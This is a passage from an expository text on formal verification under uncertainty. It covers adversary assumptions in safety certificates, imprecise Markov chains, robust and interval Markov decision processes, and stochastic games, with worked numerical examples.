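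3. The probability that they match is therefore ½ P(z is true) + ½ P(z is false) = ½.

In the program with the leak, the position depends on x, so the second step fails. The rules then require a separate analysis for each value of x. The logic can still prove useful facts about larger programs because its conditions record which values are private without mentioning tape positions. Chen and colleagues used it to verify the paging algorithm and a leader election protocol, and checked their proofs in Lean.

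### Certifying against too weak an adversary

Chen and colleagues also prove that an adaptive adversary can produce every distribution that an oblivious one can. An upper bound on harm for adaptive adversaries therefore holds for oblivious ones, but a bound for oblivious adversaries may not hold for adaptive ones.

Suppose the door with the ten-bit code now draws a new code at random for each visitor. A certificate that assumes an oblivious visitor bounds the probability of harm at 1/1024. If the visitor can read the code in a log, the true probability is 1, even though every step of the proof may be correct.

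A secret can leak without being read directly, for example through a predictable random number generator or a difference in response times. For distributed schedulers, the danger is an unnoticed channel between components. The components cannot improve a single reachability probability by agreeing on a plan or sharing coin flips beforehand, because this only averages over deterministic plans. However, a message sent during the run can improve it greatly. If the component that tosses a coin signals the result to the component that guesses it, the maximum probability of a correct guess rises from 1/2 to 1.

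If there is evidence that a leak has probability at most δ, the verifier can add δ to the bound for an oblivious adversary. This is valid because the real adversary behaves like an oblivious one until a leak occurs. With δ = 1%, the bound for the door is about 1.1%, nearly all of it due to possible leaks. If nobody can justify a value for δ, the leak becomes a nondeterministic choice too, and the bound returns to 1.

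The bound under full information is therefore worth calculating first. If it is low enough, the certificate does not need to assume that anything stays secret. If it is too high, as with the door, the smaller bound depends on the assumption that the visitor cannot learn the code, which the certificate has to state and support with evidence.

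## Markov chains with imprecise transition probabilities

A Markov chain moves between states in steps, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. An imprecise Markov chain gives each state a credal set of next-state distributions instead of a single one. It is a Markov decision process with no controller yet, so nature makes all the choices.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken each morning. A working machine breaks by the next morning with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Engineers repair a broken machine by the next morning with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the machine works today, how likely is it to be working in three days?

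### The lower transition operator

Let f be a payoff that depends on the state, and let Q(x) be the credal set for state x. The lower transition operator T turns f into a new function of the state:

(Tf)(x) = min { E_q(f) : q in Q(x) }.

The lower transition operator T maps a function f on the states to a function Tf. Its value Tf(x) is the lower expectation of f one step after the system is in state x, which is the minimum expected value of f over the transition probabilities allowed at x. The upper transition operator U takes the maximum instead. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) prove in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* that applying T to f n times gives the lower expectation of f after n steps.

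Let f be 1 if the machine is working and 0 if it is broken. One application of T gives 0.7 for a machine that works today and 0.4 for a broken one. In the second application, nature again picks the highest breakdown probability, because a working machine still has the higher value. The result for a working machine is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61.

| Days ahead | Lower, working today | Lower, broken today | Upper, working today | Upper, broken today |
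|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.861 | 0.834 |
| Limit | 4/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |

The gap between the two starting states is multiplied by 0.3 each day, so today's state matters less and less. In the limit, breakdowns balance repairs, so the lower limit v satisfies 0.3v = 0.4(1 − v), which gives v = 4/7.

The proof that n applications are enough is by induction on the number of steps. Let g(y) be the lower expectation from state y with n − 1 steps left. Whatever nature does after the first step, the expected payoff from y is at least g(y), so the expected payoff from x is at least (Tg)(x). Nature can achieve this value because each state has its own credal set, and a choice at one state does not restrict the choice at another.

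The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with n. The machine has four extreme transition matrices, one for each combination of an extreme breakdown probability and an extreme repair probability. Over ten days, these form 4^10 (about a million) sequences. Using the operator takes only 20 small minimisations, two for each day.

The calculation has to run backwards from the payoff. Suppose a parcel travels by road or rail, with unknown odds. Road takes it to depot A or depot B with equal probability, and rail takes it to depot C. The probability that it reaches the customer on time is 1 from A, 0 from B and 1/2 from C. The backward calculation gives a probability of 1/2 for both road and rail, so the parcel arrives on time with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the odds of road or rail.

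Working forwards with bounds on the probabilities of events gives a lower bound of only 1/4, because these bounds don't record that A and B are equally likely, so they allow B and C to have probability 1/2 each. De Cooman and colleagues find the same loss of precision in Škulj's earlier method, which also carries bounds forwards.

### Three readings of the same sets

The credal sets do not determine whether the transition probabilities chosen from them must stay the same at every step. In *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, T'Joens and De Bock (2021) distinguish three interpretations of an imprecise Markov chain.

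- Fixed: one unknown transition matrix applies at every step. The technical name is repetition independence.
- Time-varying: the matrix may change from step to step, but not in response to what has happened (complete independence). Hartfiel and Seneta's "Markov set chains", which *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) describes as an early set-valued approach, have this form.
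- History-dependent: the next-state distribution may depend on the whole past, as long as it belongs to the current state's credal set (epistemic irrelevance).

Suppose a system stays in its current state with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1, and otherwise leaves. If p is fixed, the probability that it stays once and then leaves is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If p may vary with time, p can be 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, so the probability of staying once and then leaving can be 1.

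The table compares the upper bounds for this question and for three questions about the machine, which is working today.

| Question | Fixed | Time-varying | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system stay once and then leave? | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Will the machine be in the same state in one day and in three days? | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.831 |
| Will the machine be working in three days? | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
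| What is the expected number of days until the first breakdown? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the second question, nature does better if its choices can depend on earlier states. Suppose the machine is working on day two. If it was also working on day one, nature picks a breakdown probability of 0.1 to make it more likely to keep working, but if it was broken on day one, nature picks 0.3 to make it more likely to break again. A time-varying chain has to use the same breakdown probability in both cases. Unlike a fixed chain, though, it can change the repair probability, using 0.4 before day two and 0.6 before day three.

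De Cooman and colleagues prove that the time-varying and history-dependent readings always give the same bounds for a payoff that depends on the state at a single time. The bounds match because nature's best choice at each step of the backward calculation depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. The fixed reading can give narrower bounds for such a payoff, although it gives the same bounds in the third question.

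The fixed reading suits a physical constant, such as the failure rate of a sealed part. The time-varying reading may suit a probability that depends on the weather, but one that depends on a person who remembers what happened needs the history-dependent reading. T'Joens and De Bock report that there are almost no efficient methods for the fixed reading. The transition operator still gives valid bounds in that case, though they may be wider than necessary.

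### Hitting times

A system's hitting time is the time until it first enters a target set of states, and its hitting probability is the probability that it ever does. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, prove that the bounds on the expected hitting time and the hitting probability are the same for fixed chains and for history-dependent processes. The time-varying reading lies between these two, so it gives the same bounds. The result also covers a model that Shafer and Vovk define through repeated betting instead of sets of distributions.

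For the lower expected hitting time h, the argument runs as follows.

1. At a target state, h is 0. At any other state, h(x) = 1 + (Th)(x), because the system takes one step and then faces the same problem from its new state.
2. At each state, some distribution in the credal set attains the minimum in Th. Together, these distributions form a single transition matrix.
3. With this matrix, h satisfies the ordinary equation for the expected hitting time of a fixed chain. That chain's expected hitting time is the smallest non-negative solution, so it is at most h.
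4. No permitted process can have an expected hitting time below h. The fixed chain's expected hitting time is therefore exactly h.

The proof for the upper expected hitting time is longer. Memoryless choices are enough for nature, as they are for a scheduler in an MDP, because neither problem has a time limit. The result requires the credal sets to be closed and convex. It also requires rectangularity, which means that nature can choose from the sets separately at each state.

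In an ordinary Markov chain with finitely many states, the expected hitting time is finite exactly when the hitting probability is 1. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, show that the upper expected hitting time is finite exactly when the lower hitting probability is 1. If a rover is certain to reach its charger under every permitted chain, its worst-case expected travel time is finite. The proof uses a fixed chain that attains the upper expected hitting time and reaches the target with probability 1.

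Exchanging "upper" and "lower" makes the statement false. In the counterexample, nature picks a whole number n of at least 2. At each step the system reaches the target with probability 1/n, falls into a trap with probability 1/n², and otherwise stays put. It eventually reaches the target with probability n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, so the upper hitting probability is 1. But both chances of moving shrink to zero as n grows, and in the limiting chain the system never moves. No permitted chain reaches the target with probability 1, so even the lower expected hitting time is infinite.

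*Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that alternate between solving a linear system for one chain and using the solution to pick a better extreme point of each credal set.

In the earlier example of the machine with a careful and a fast setting, the target is a breakdown, and h is its probability. If the operator always uses the careful setting, h = 0.01 + 0.49h, so h is about 0.020. One fast attempt followed by careful ones gives 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.020 = 0.051, which is higher, so the algorithm switches to the fast setting. Solving h = 0.05 + 0.05h gives the earlier answer, 1/19. Switching back to a careful attempt would give only 0.036, so the algorithm stops with the exact maximum after solving two equations.

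In experiments, the algorithms needed far fewer rounds than the theoretical worst case. The equation for upper hitting probabilities can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest, as it is for loops.

### Limits and long-run averages

The machine's bounds converge to values that do not depend on its starting state. De Cooman and colleagues prove that this happens in every imprecise Markov chain that is "regularly absorbing".

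- There is a group of states that the system can reach from anywhere. More exactly, for each state in the group and every large enough n, the upper probability of being in that state after n steps is positive from every starting state.
- Nature cannot keep the system out of this group forever. From every state outside it, the lower probability of being in the group after some number of steps is positive.

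The upper and lower expectations of any payoff then converge, and their limits do not depend on the credal set for the initial state. Both states of the machine belong to the group, so the second part holds automatically. It does not hold for a component that is never repaired and fails each day with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The component's group contains only the failed state, and a working component never enters that state if the failure probability is 0 every day. The upper probability that the component works stays at 1 if it works today, and at 0 if it has already failed.

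The limits may contain very little information. Suppose a light alternates between on and off every second, except that nature has a 1% chance of picking the next state each time. If the light is on now, its probability of being on in 100 seconds lies between 0.37 and 1. De Cooman and colleagues show that the bounds tend to 0 and 1 however small the chance of interference. If a fair coin flip determined the light's state each second instead, the same 1% interference would give limits of 0.495 and 0.505.

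For many safety questions, the fraction of time a system spends in a dangerous state matters more than its state at one particular moment. T'Joens and De Bock study an example equivalent to this one. A gate always closes after being open for one minute. When it is closed, it may open in the next minute with any probability from 0 to 1. For any minute from the second onwards, the upper probability that it is open is 1. But it can never be open two minutes in a row, so in the long run it is open at most half the time.

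The calculation for averages adds the payoff at each step. It starts with W₁ = f and sets W_k = f + U(W_{k−1}). Dividing W_k by k gives the upper expected average over k steps. For the gate, f is 1 when it is open and 0 when it is closed. If we list the value starting from closed first and the value starting from open second, then W₁ = (0, 1), W₂ = (1, 1), W₃ = (1, 2) and W₄ = (2, 2). The expected average over four steps is therefore at most 1/2 from either state.

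T'Joens and De Bock prove that these bounds converge to limits that do not depend on the starting state if and only if some group of states can be reached from every state and nature cannot avoid that group forever. This condition is weaker than the one for single times because it allows the system to alternate within the group. The limits are the same under all three readings.

The three readings can give different probabilities for the gate's state at a single time, even in the long run. Suppose the gate is open now and has a fixed probability q of opening when closed. The probability that it is open is always below 1/2 after an odd number of minutes, but can be 1 after an even number, because the gate alternates when q = 1. The upper probability therefore does not converge for a fixed chain, whereas under the other two readings it is 1 from the second minute onwards.

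These results concern expected averages. *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) proves versions of the ergodic theorem, which concerns averages along individual runs.

### Continuous time

A machine can break at any moment, not just overnight. In continuous time, the model has transition rates instead of probabilities. The lower rate operator R gives the lowest rate at which the expected payoff can change:

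(Rf)(x) = min over the permitted rates of the sum, over all other states y, of rate(x to y) × (f(y) − f(x)).

Over a short time δ, the lower expectation is approximately f + δRf. *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Krak, De Bock and Siebes, 2016) builds the theory on such operators. To cover a longer time t, we divide it into n short steps, apply this approximation n times and let n grow. With a single rate matrix, the limit is the usual matrix exponential. With a set of matrices, the rates that minimise the expectation can change over time, so in general the limit is not the exponential of any single matrix.

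Suppose the machine breaks at a rate between 0.1 and 0.3 per day, and engineers repair it at a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 per day. If it is working now, the lower probability that it is working one day later is 0.7 when calculated in one step, 0.779 in ten steps and 0.784 in the limit. Because the worst rates stay the same over time, the lower probability after t days is exactly 4/7 + 3/7 × e^(−0.7t).

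The steps must not be too long. *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2017), a later paper on computation, proves that the approximation is a valid lower transition operator if δ times the norm of R is at most 2, which means that δ times the highest total rate of leaving any state is at most 1. With longer steps, the approximation could give a negative probability of staying in the same state.

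### A reliability calculation

De Cooman and colleagues apply their method to systems that fail when at least k of their n components fail. The analyst goes through the components one by one, and the state is the number of failures so far. This takes n steps, whereas there are 2^n combinations of working and failed components to list.

Suppose a plant has ten pumps and shuts down if three or more fail during a storm. Experts put each pump's failure probability between 0.02 and 0.10. Extra failures can only make a shutdown more likely, so the worst case has every pump at 0.10 and the best has every pump at 0.02. If the pumps fail independently, the shutdown probability is between 0.09% and 7.0%. Using the midpoint, 0.06, for every pump would give 1.9%, just over a quarter of the upper bound.

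The 7.0% bound holds even if one pump's failure changes the risk for the next, as long as that risk stays between 0.02 and 0.10. A common cause of failure can break this condition. If a flood has an 8% chance of disabling all ten pumps and nothing else can go wrong, each pump fails with probability 0.08, which is inside the experts' interval. But the plant shuts down with probability 8%, above the supposed maximum, because once one pump has failed, the next is certain to fail. The experts therefore have to give bounds that hold whatever has happened to the other pumps.

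## Decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, adds a controller to an imprecise Markov chain. At each step the controller picks an action, nature picks next-state probabilities from the set permitted for that action, and the next state is drawn from those probabilities. The designer looks for a policy (the usual term here for a scheduler) that does well whatever nature picks.

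The simplest MDP with uncertain transition probabilities is the interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability, and nature may pick any distribution within the bounds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to the bounded-parameter MDPs of Givan, Leach and Dean (2000). Iyengar and, independently, El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) developed the theory for more general sets of distributions. El Ghaoui and Nilim were concerned that the best policy for a set of estimated probabilities may be very sensitive to errors in the estimates.

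### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the controller collects rewards and wants to maximise their total. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

- V(s) is the largest expected total reward that the controller can guarantee from state s.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.
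- P(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that nature may pick from after action a. The minimum over this set is the lower transition operator of the previous section, with one credal set for each action.
- The sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The maximum is outside the minimum, so nature's choice of distribution can depend on the action. From any initial guess for V, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 applications.

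The probability of harm involves no rewards and no discounting. V is fixed at 1 in harmful states, the controller minimises V, and nature maximises it. The correct V is the least solution, as it is for loops.

### Nature's choice within intervals

Each round requires solving nature's minimisation for every state and action. Suppose an action has three possible successors, worth 0, 5 and 10.

| Value of successor | Permitted probability | Worst case | Best case |
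|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected value | | 3 | 7.5 |

A greedy rule finds the worst case.

1. Give every successor its lower bound. This uses up 0.4 of the probability and leaves 0.6.
2. Raise the least valuable successor to its upper bound, 0.5. This takes another 0.4 and leaves 0.2.
3. Give the remaining 0.2 to the next successor, which brings it to 0.4. The most valuable successor stays at 0.1.

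The rule is correct because, under any other permitted distribution, some probability could be moved to a less valuable successor, which would lower the expected value. For the best case, the rule starts from the most valuable successor instead.

Sorting the successors takes much less computation than listing the corners of the permitted set. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of examples in which the number of corners grows exponentially. With 11 successors, each with a probability between 1/12 and 3/12, there are 2,772 corners.

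Intervals can change which policy is best. In the example of the machine that repeats a job until it succeeds or breaks down, the operator is now the controller and wants to avoid a breakdown. With the single probabilities given earlier, always using the careful setting leads to a breakdown with probability 2.0%, and always using the fast setting with probability 5.3%. Now suppose the probabilities given earlier were only estimates.

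| Setting | Job succeeds | Machine breaks down | Try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.005 to 0.03 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| Fast | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Nature first raises the probability of a breakdown, then the probability of another attempt, because each attempt is another chance to break down. For the careful setting this gives h = 0.03 + 0.57h, so h is about 7.0%. For the fast setting it gives h = 0.06 + 0.09h, so h is about 6.6%. The fast setting therefore has the better guarantee, although it looks much worse under the estimated probabilities.

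### Rectangularity

In the Bellman equation, nature chooses a distribution at each state and action independently of its other choices. This matches the model if the permitted set is (s, a)-rectangular, meaning that any combination of permitted distributions, one for each state and action, is permitted. Interval MDPs have this property. A set is s-rectangular if nature's choices at different states are independent but its choices for different actions at the same state may be linked.

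Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why independence between states matters. Once the controller's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. Its actions at a state are the distributions it may pick there, and its reward is minus the controller's. Dynamic programming can solve an ordinary MDP by picking the best action at each state separately because any combination of actions forms a valid policy. Rectangularity lets nature combine its choices in the same way, so the worst choices at each state together form one permitted model. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, Iyengar also showed that the best guaranteed reward is the same whether nature must keep its choices fixed or may change them at every visit.

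Under s-rectangularity, the controller may need to randomise. In an example equivalent to one from Suilen and colleagues, one action earns 100 − 50x and another earns 50 + 50x, where nature picks x between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it can limit the controller to 55 whichever action the controller takes. If nature must pick x without seeing the action, the controller can choose between the two by tossing a fair coin and earn 75 on average, whatever x is. As with the courier's coin toss, this works only if nobody who influences x can see the coin.

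Many real sets are not rectangular, because one hidden parameter affects several states. Suppose a rover has to cross sand and then clay, and the ground has wetness w between 0 and 1. Rain makes sand firmer and clay softer, so the rover gets stuck in the sand with probability 0.2(1 − w) and in the clay with probability 0.2w. For any single value of w, the probability of getting stuck somewhere is at most 0.20. The Bellman equation lets nature choose dry sand and wet clay together, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

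The higher figure is still a valid bound, as it is when a program gives one unknown several names. How much it overstates the risk depends on the parameter. If rain made both kinds of ground worse, the same value of w would be worst everywhere, and the Bellman equation would give the exact answer.

### Why linked choices are hard to analyse

Computing the exact worst case for a non-rectangular set is NP-hard, even if linear inequalities describe the set and the policy is fixed. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) credits this theorem to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

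Grand-Clément adapts a proof that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip along given one-way roads can visit each of n towns exactly once.

1. Make each town a state. Nature picks the probability of leaving along each road, and the controller has nothing to decide.
2. Require the probabilities of the roads into each town to add up to one as well. This links nature's choices in different towns, so the set is convex but not rectangular.
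3. Pay the traveller 1 for every step spent in the home town, with discounting. Nature wants to delay each return home. But the condition in step 2 makes the traveller spend equal shares of time in all the towns that the trip keeps revisiting, so the average time between returns is at most n.
4. For a given average, the discounted payment is smallest if the time between returns never varies. The payment is therefore at least 1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can achieve this value only if the traveller always returns after exactly n steps, and that requires a round trip through all the towns.

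Comparing the worst-case payment with 1/(1 − γⁿ) therefore answers the question about the towns.

The table summarizes what is known for discounted rewards and convex sets. It combines the survey by Suilen and colleagues with newer results for sets defined by linear inequalities, from *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026).

| Permitted set | Policies that suffice | Evaluating a fixed policy | Deciding whether any policy guarantees a given value |
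|---|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time | in NP; polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |
| s-rectangular | memoryless, randomised | polynomial time | in PSPACE |
| Neither | full history, randomised | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"In NP" means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a policy. "In PSPACE" means that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though this may take exponential time. Suilen and Pérez also show that a polynomial-time algorithm for the top row that worked for every discount factor would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a class of infinite games on graphs.

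Their polynomial-time method for a fixed discount factor is robust policy iteration. It evaluates a policy's worst case with one large linear program, improves the policy and repeats. In a test with 10,000 states, it took about 6.5 minutes, compared with 88 minutes for repeated use of the Bellman equation. With 160,000 states, robust policy iteration ran out of memory and the Bellman method exceeded a two-hour limit.

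Some researchers have looked for sets of transition probabilities that allow limited links between states. For example, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds the transition probabilities from r shared factors, which nature picks separately, and turns nature's problem into an MDP with r states. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) conclude in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only s-rectangular models are tractable in full generality.

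### A few candidate models

A modeller who can list the possible transition probabilities can use a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite list of MDPs that share states, actions and rewards and differ only in those probabilities. Nature picks one of the MDPs at the start and cannot switch. Operations researchers study similar models, for example in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021).

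Memory becomes useful because the controller can learn which model it is in. Grand-Clément's example amounts to a panel with two buttons, only one of which works, and the controller does not know which. Without memory, it can do no better than press each button with probability 1/2, which gives an expected five successes in ten attempts. With memory, it can press one at random, observe the result, and press the working button every time afterwards, which raises the expected number to 9.5.

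Replacing the two models with an interval removes this advantage. If the first button may work with any probability from 0 to 1, and the second works whenever the first would not, nature can pick 1/2. Each press then works with probability 1/2 whichever button is chosen, so the controller learns nothing and the guarantee falls to five. Filling in the points between two distributions does not change the bounds on a single probability for a fixed policy, but it can lower the guarantee when the controller can learn.

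Keeping the list separate requires more computation. The controller does not know which model is the real one, so the problem is a special case of planning with hidden states, though easier than the general case. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether a policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every model is PSPACE-complete, while the same question for general hidden-state problems is EXPTIME-complete and so provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

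### Intervals from data

Engineers often get the intervals from repeated trials. If an event with probability p occurs in a fraction f of N independent trials, then by Hoeffding's inequality, f and p differ by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²).

Suppose a rover must cross five kinds of ground, and engineers test it N times on each. It gets stuck in 2% of the trials on each kind. To have 99% confidence in all five intervals together, the engineers allow each interval an error probability of 0.2%, which gives ε = √(3.45/N). The last column is the upper bound on the probability of getting stuck somewhere on the route.

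| Trials on each kind of ground | Interval for getting stuck | Bound for the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 0.206 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.079 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.039 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.014 to 0.026 | 12% |

Treating the 2% estimates as exact would give 9.6%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many trials, and small errors accumulate along the route. Hoeffding's inequality also gives wider intervals than necessary for rare events. After 1,000 trials, an exact binomial interval would have an upper end of about 0.04 instead of 0.079.

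The final guarantee then contains two probabilities. After 10,000 trials, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that the rover gets stuck with probability at most 18%. The 18% is a bound on the chance of getting stuck in a single run, while the 99% is how reliably collecting data this way produces a correct bound. Grand-Clément states the general rule that a policy earns at least its calculated worst-case reward with probability no lower than the probability that the permitted set contains the true model. Wiesemann and colleagues build their sets from observed histories to obtain this kind of guarantee. The guarantee does not give the probability that the bound is right for the data actually collected, which would require a prior.

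Suppose a verifier approves a design only if the calculated bound on the probability of harm is at most 5%, and the permitted set misses the true model with probability at most 1%. These two bounds add, so the probability that the verifier approves the design and harm then occurs in a run is at most 6%.

The 99% holds only if the trials are independent, conditions in use match those in the tests, and the engineers fix the number of trials in advance. If they instead check the bound after every trial and stop when it looks good enough, they have many chances to be misled. Confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, solve this problem, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to MDPs.

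### Intervals from a grid

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, but an MDP solver needs a finite list of states, so engineers divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state. Suppose the drone moves into the next cell with probability 0.3 from one edge of its current cell and 0.7 from the other. The interval for that transition must then cover at least 0.3 to 0.7 even if the engineers know the physics perfectly, so more data can't narrow it past that range, though a finer grid can.

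When the physics is not fully known, the interval has to cover both kinds of error. Bahmani and colleagues describe two methods. If the drone's motion is linear and known apart from random disturbances, engineers can work out which cells it might reach and estimate the probabilities from samples of the disturbances. If the motion is unknown and nonlinear, they need a limit on how quickly the motion can change from one position to another (a Lipschitz constant). They use this limit to calculate a region that certainly contains the possible next positions. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) also uses interval MDPs for systems that engineers know only from data.

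Finer grids take more computation because they have many more transitions. In the drone models that Bahmani and colleagues test, increasing the number of states from 787 to 2,430 raises the number of transitions from 0.52 million to 14.9 million. They report running times for these models, but not how the guarantees depend on the number of samples.

### Temporal properties and automata

Some requirements concern a whole infinite run, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again and never enters the pit". Engineers write them in a language such as linear temporal logic. The standard method translates the requirement into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run and accepts it if the requirement holds. A verifier then analyses a combined model that tracks the states of both the system and the automaton.

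Small automata often have to guess. For the requirement "from some time on, the robot stays in a safe room", an automaton can guess when the robot has arrived for good, and reject the run if the robot later leaves the safe rooms. In the combined model, the controller makes the guess. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if leaving the guesses to the controller never lowers the probability of success in an ordinary MDP. In this example, the controller can wait to guess until the robot can no longer leave the safe rooms.

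Bahmani and colleagues show that these automata remain valid for any interval MDP that is stable, meaning that every transition either is impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Nature can then change the probabilities but cannot remove a transition. If some transition has a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound, nature can block it indefinitely, and the method may fail.

Suppose the robot starts in safe room A. A door leads from A through an unsafe corridor to safe room B, which has no exit. At each step nature chooses the probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, that the door opens, and the robot goes through if it does. The requirement is certain to hold, since the robot either stays in A forever or ends up in B. But if the controller guesses while the robot is in A, nature opens the door and the automaton rejects the run. If the controller waits for B, nature keeps the door shut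 and the automaton never accepts. The combined model therefore gives a guarantee of 0 instead of 1. If the door had to open with probability at least 0.01 at each step, the robot would reach B with probability 1, and the controller could safely guess there.

Unstable models require automata that are "good for games", meaning that a strategy can resolve their nondeterministic choices from the past alone, whatever the opponent does. Deterministic automata always qualify because they have no such choices, but they can be exponentially larger.

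Stability also justifies a second shortcut from ordinary MDPs, which is to find the states from which success is certain and then maximise the probability of reaching them. This can fail in unstable models, as in the following example, which works like a counterexample given by Bahmani and colleagues. A robot has to visit its base infinitely often, and a permanent dock counts as the base. From the base, a direct route reaches the dock with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends in a ditch. On a patrol, nature either sends the robot back to the base or into a tunnel, from which it reaches the dock with probability 2/3 and otherwise gets stuck. Patrolling every time guarantees success with probability at least 2/3, because returning to the base for ever also counts as success. But nature can reduce the probability of reaching the dock on patrol to 0 by always sending the robot back to the base.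 Maximising only that probability therefore selects the direct route and gives 1/3.

In both examples the error makes the guarantee too low. A verifier would not approve an unsafe system because of it, but might reject a safe one or choose a worse policy.

For stable models, Bahmani and colleagues give two algorithms. One is a version of value iteration whose final result never exceeds the true guarantee. The other starts with an arbitrary choice for nature, finds the controller's best policy against it, uses the greedy rule to find a choice for nature that is worse for the controller, and repeats. It converged after about five rounds in a model with 1,600 states. Its values approach the guarantee from above, so stopping it early would overstate the probability of success.

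Bahmani and colleagues expect models learned by trial and error to be stable, because every transition seen in the data has a positive probability. This reasoning doesn't cover transitions that haven't been seen yet. If a machine never breaks down in 1,000 trials, its breakdown probability could still be as high as 0.46% at 99% confidence. Leaving breakdowns out keeps the model stable but omits a possible harm from the analysis. If the model includes them with an interval from 0 to 0.46%, it becomes unstable, and the verifier needs the stronger automata.

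## Stochastic games against an adversarial environment

In a robust MDP, the controller's opponent can only adjust probabilities within permitted sets. When the environment includes a driver, an operator or an attacker, that party also chooses actions, so the model has two kinds of nondeterministic choice. The controller's choices are angelic, because the designer can pick the best ones, while the other party's are demonic.

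Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road. From the kerb it can take an underpass or use a crossing, where an approaching driver decides whether to stop.

| Choice | Made by | Across | Failed | Back at the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the underpass | robot | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stop for the robot | driver | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keep driving | driver | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the analyst treats every choice as demonic, the robot takes the underpass and gets across with probability 0.6, but this ignores the designer's control over the robot. If every choice is angelic, the probability is 0.9, but only because all drivers are assumed to stop. The robot can guarantee 0.75, and finding that number requires modeling the crossing as a game between the robot and the drivers.

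### Turn-based and concurrent games

A stochastic game has a set of states and two players, here called Max and Min. Max wants to reach a target state, and Min wants to prevent this. In a concurrent game, both players choose an action at each step without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions together determine the probability of each next state. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, as in the road example. An MDP is a game in which Min never has a choice. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley.

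A strategy is a scheduler for one player's choices, and may use memory and randomisation. Both players see the whole history, so the only hidden information is the opponent's current move. Write P(σ, τ) for the probability of reaching the target when Max uses strategy σ and Min uses τ. The game has two values:

- lower value = sup over σ of inf over τ of P(σ, τ)
- upper value = inf over τ of sup over σ of P(σ, τ)

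Sup and inf mean the maximum and minimum, except that no strategy needs to attain them. The lower value is what Max can guarantee even if Min knows Max's strategy. The upper value is the limit Min can impose even if Max knows Min's strategy. If the two values are equal, the game is determined, and that number is its value. Kiefer and colleagues note that every reachability game with finitely many actions is determined.

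Matching pennies shows why the order of moves matters. Each player lays down a coin, and Max wins if the faces match.

| Order of play | Probability of winning that Max can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Max moves first, and Min sees the coin | 0 |
| Both move at once | 1/2 |
| Min moves first, and Max sees the coin | 1 |

Suppose Max shows heads with probability p in the simultaneous game. Min can then hold Max's chance of winning to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most 1/2. Min can also keep it at 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. Without randomisation, the lower value would be 0 and the upper value 1, so the game would have no value.

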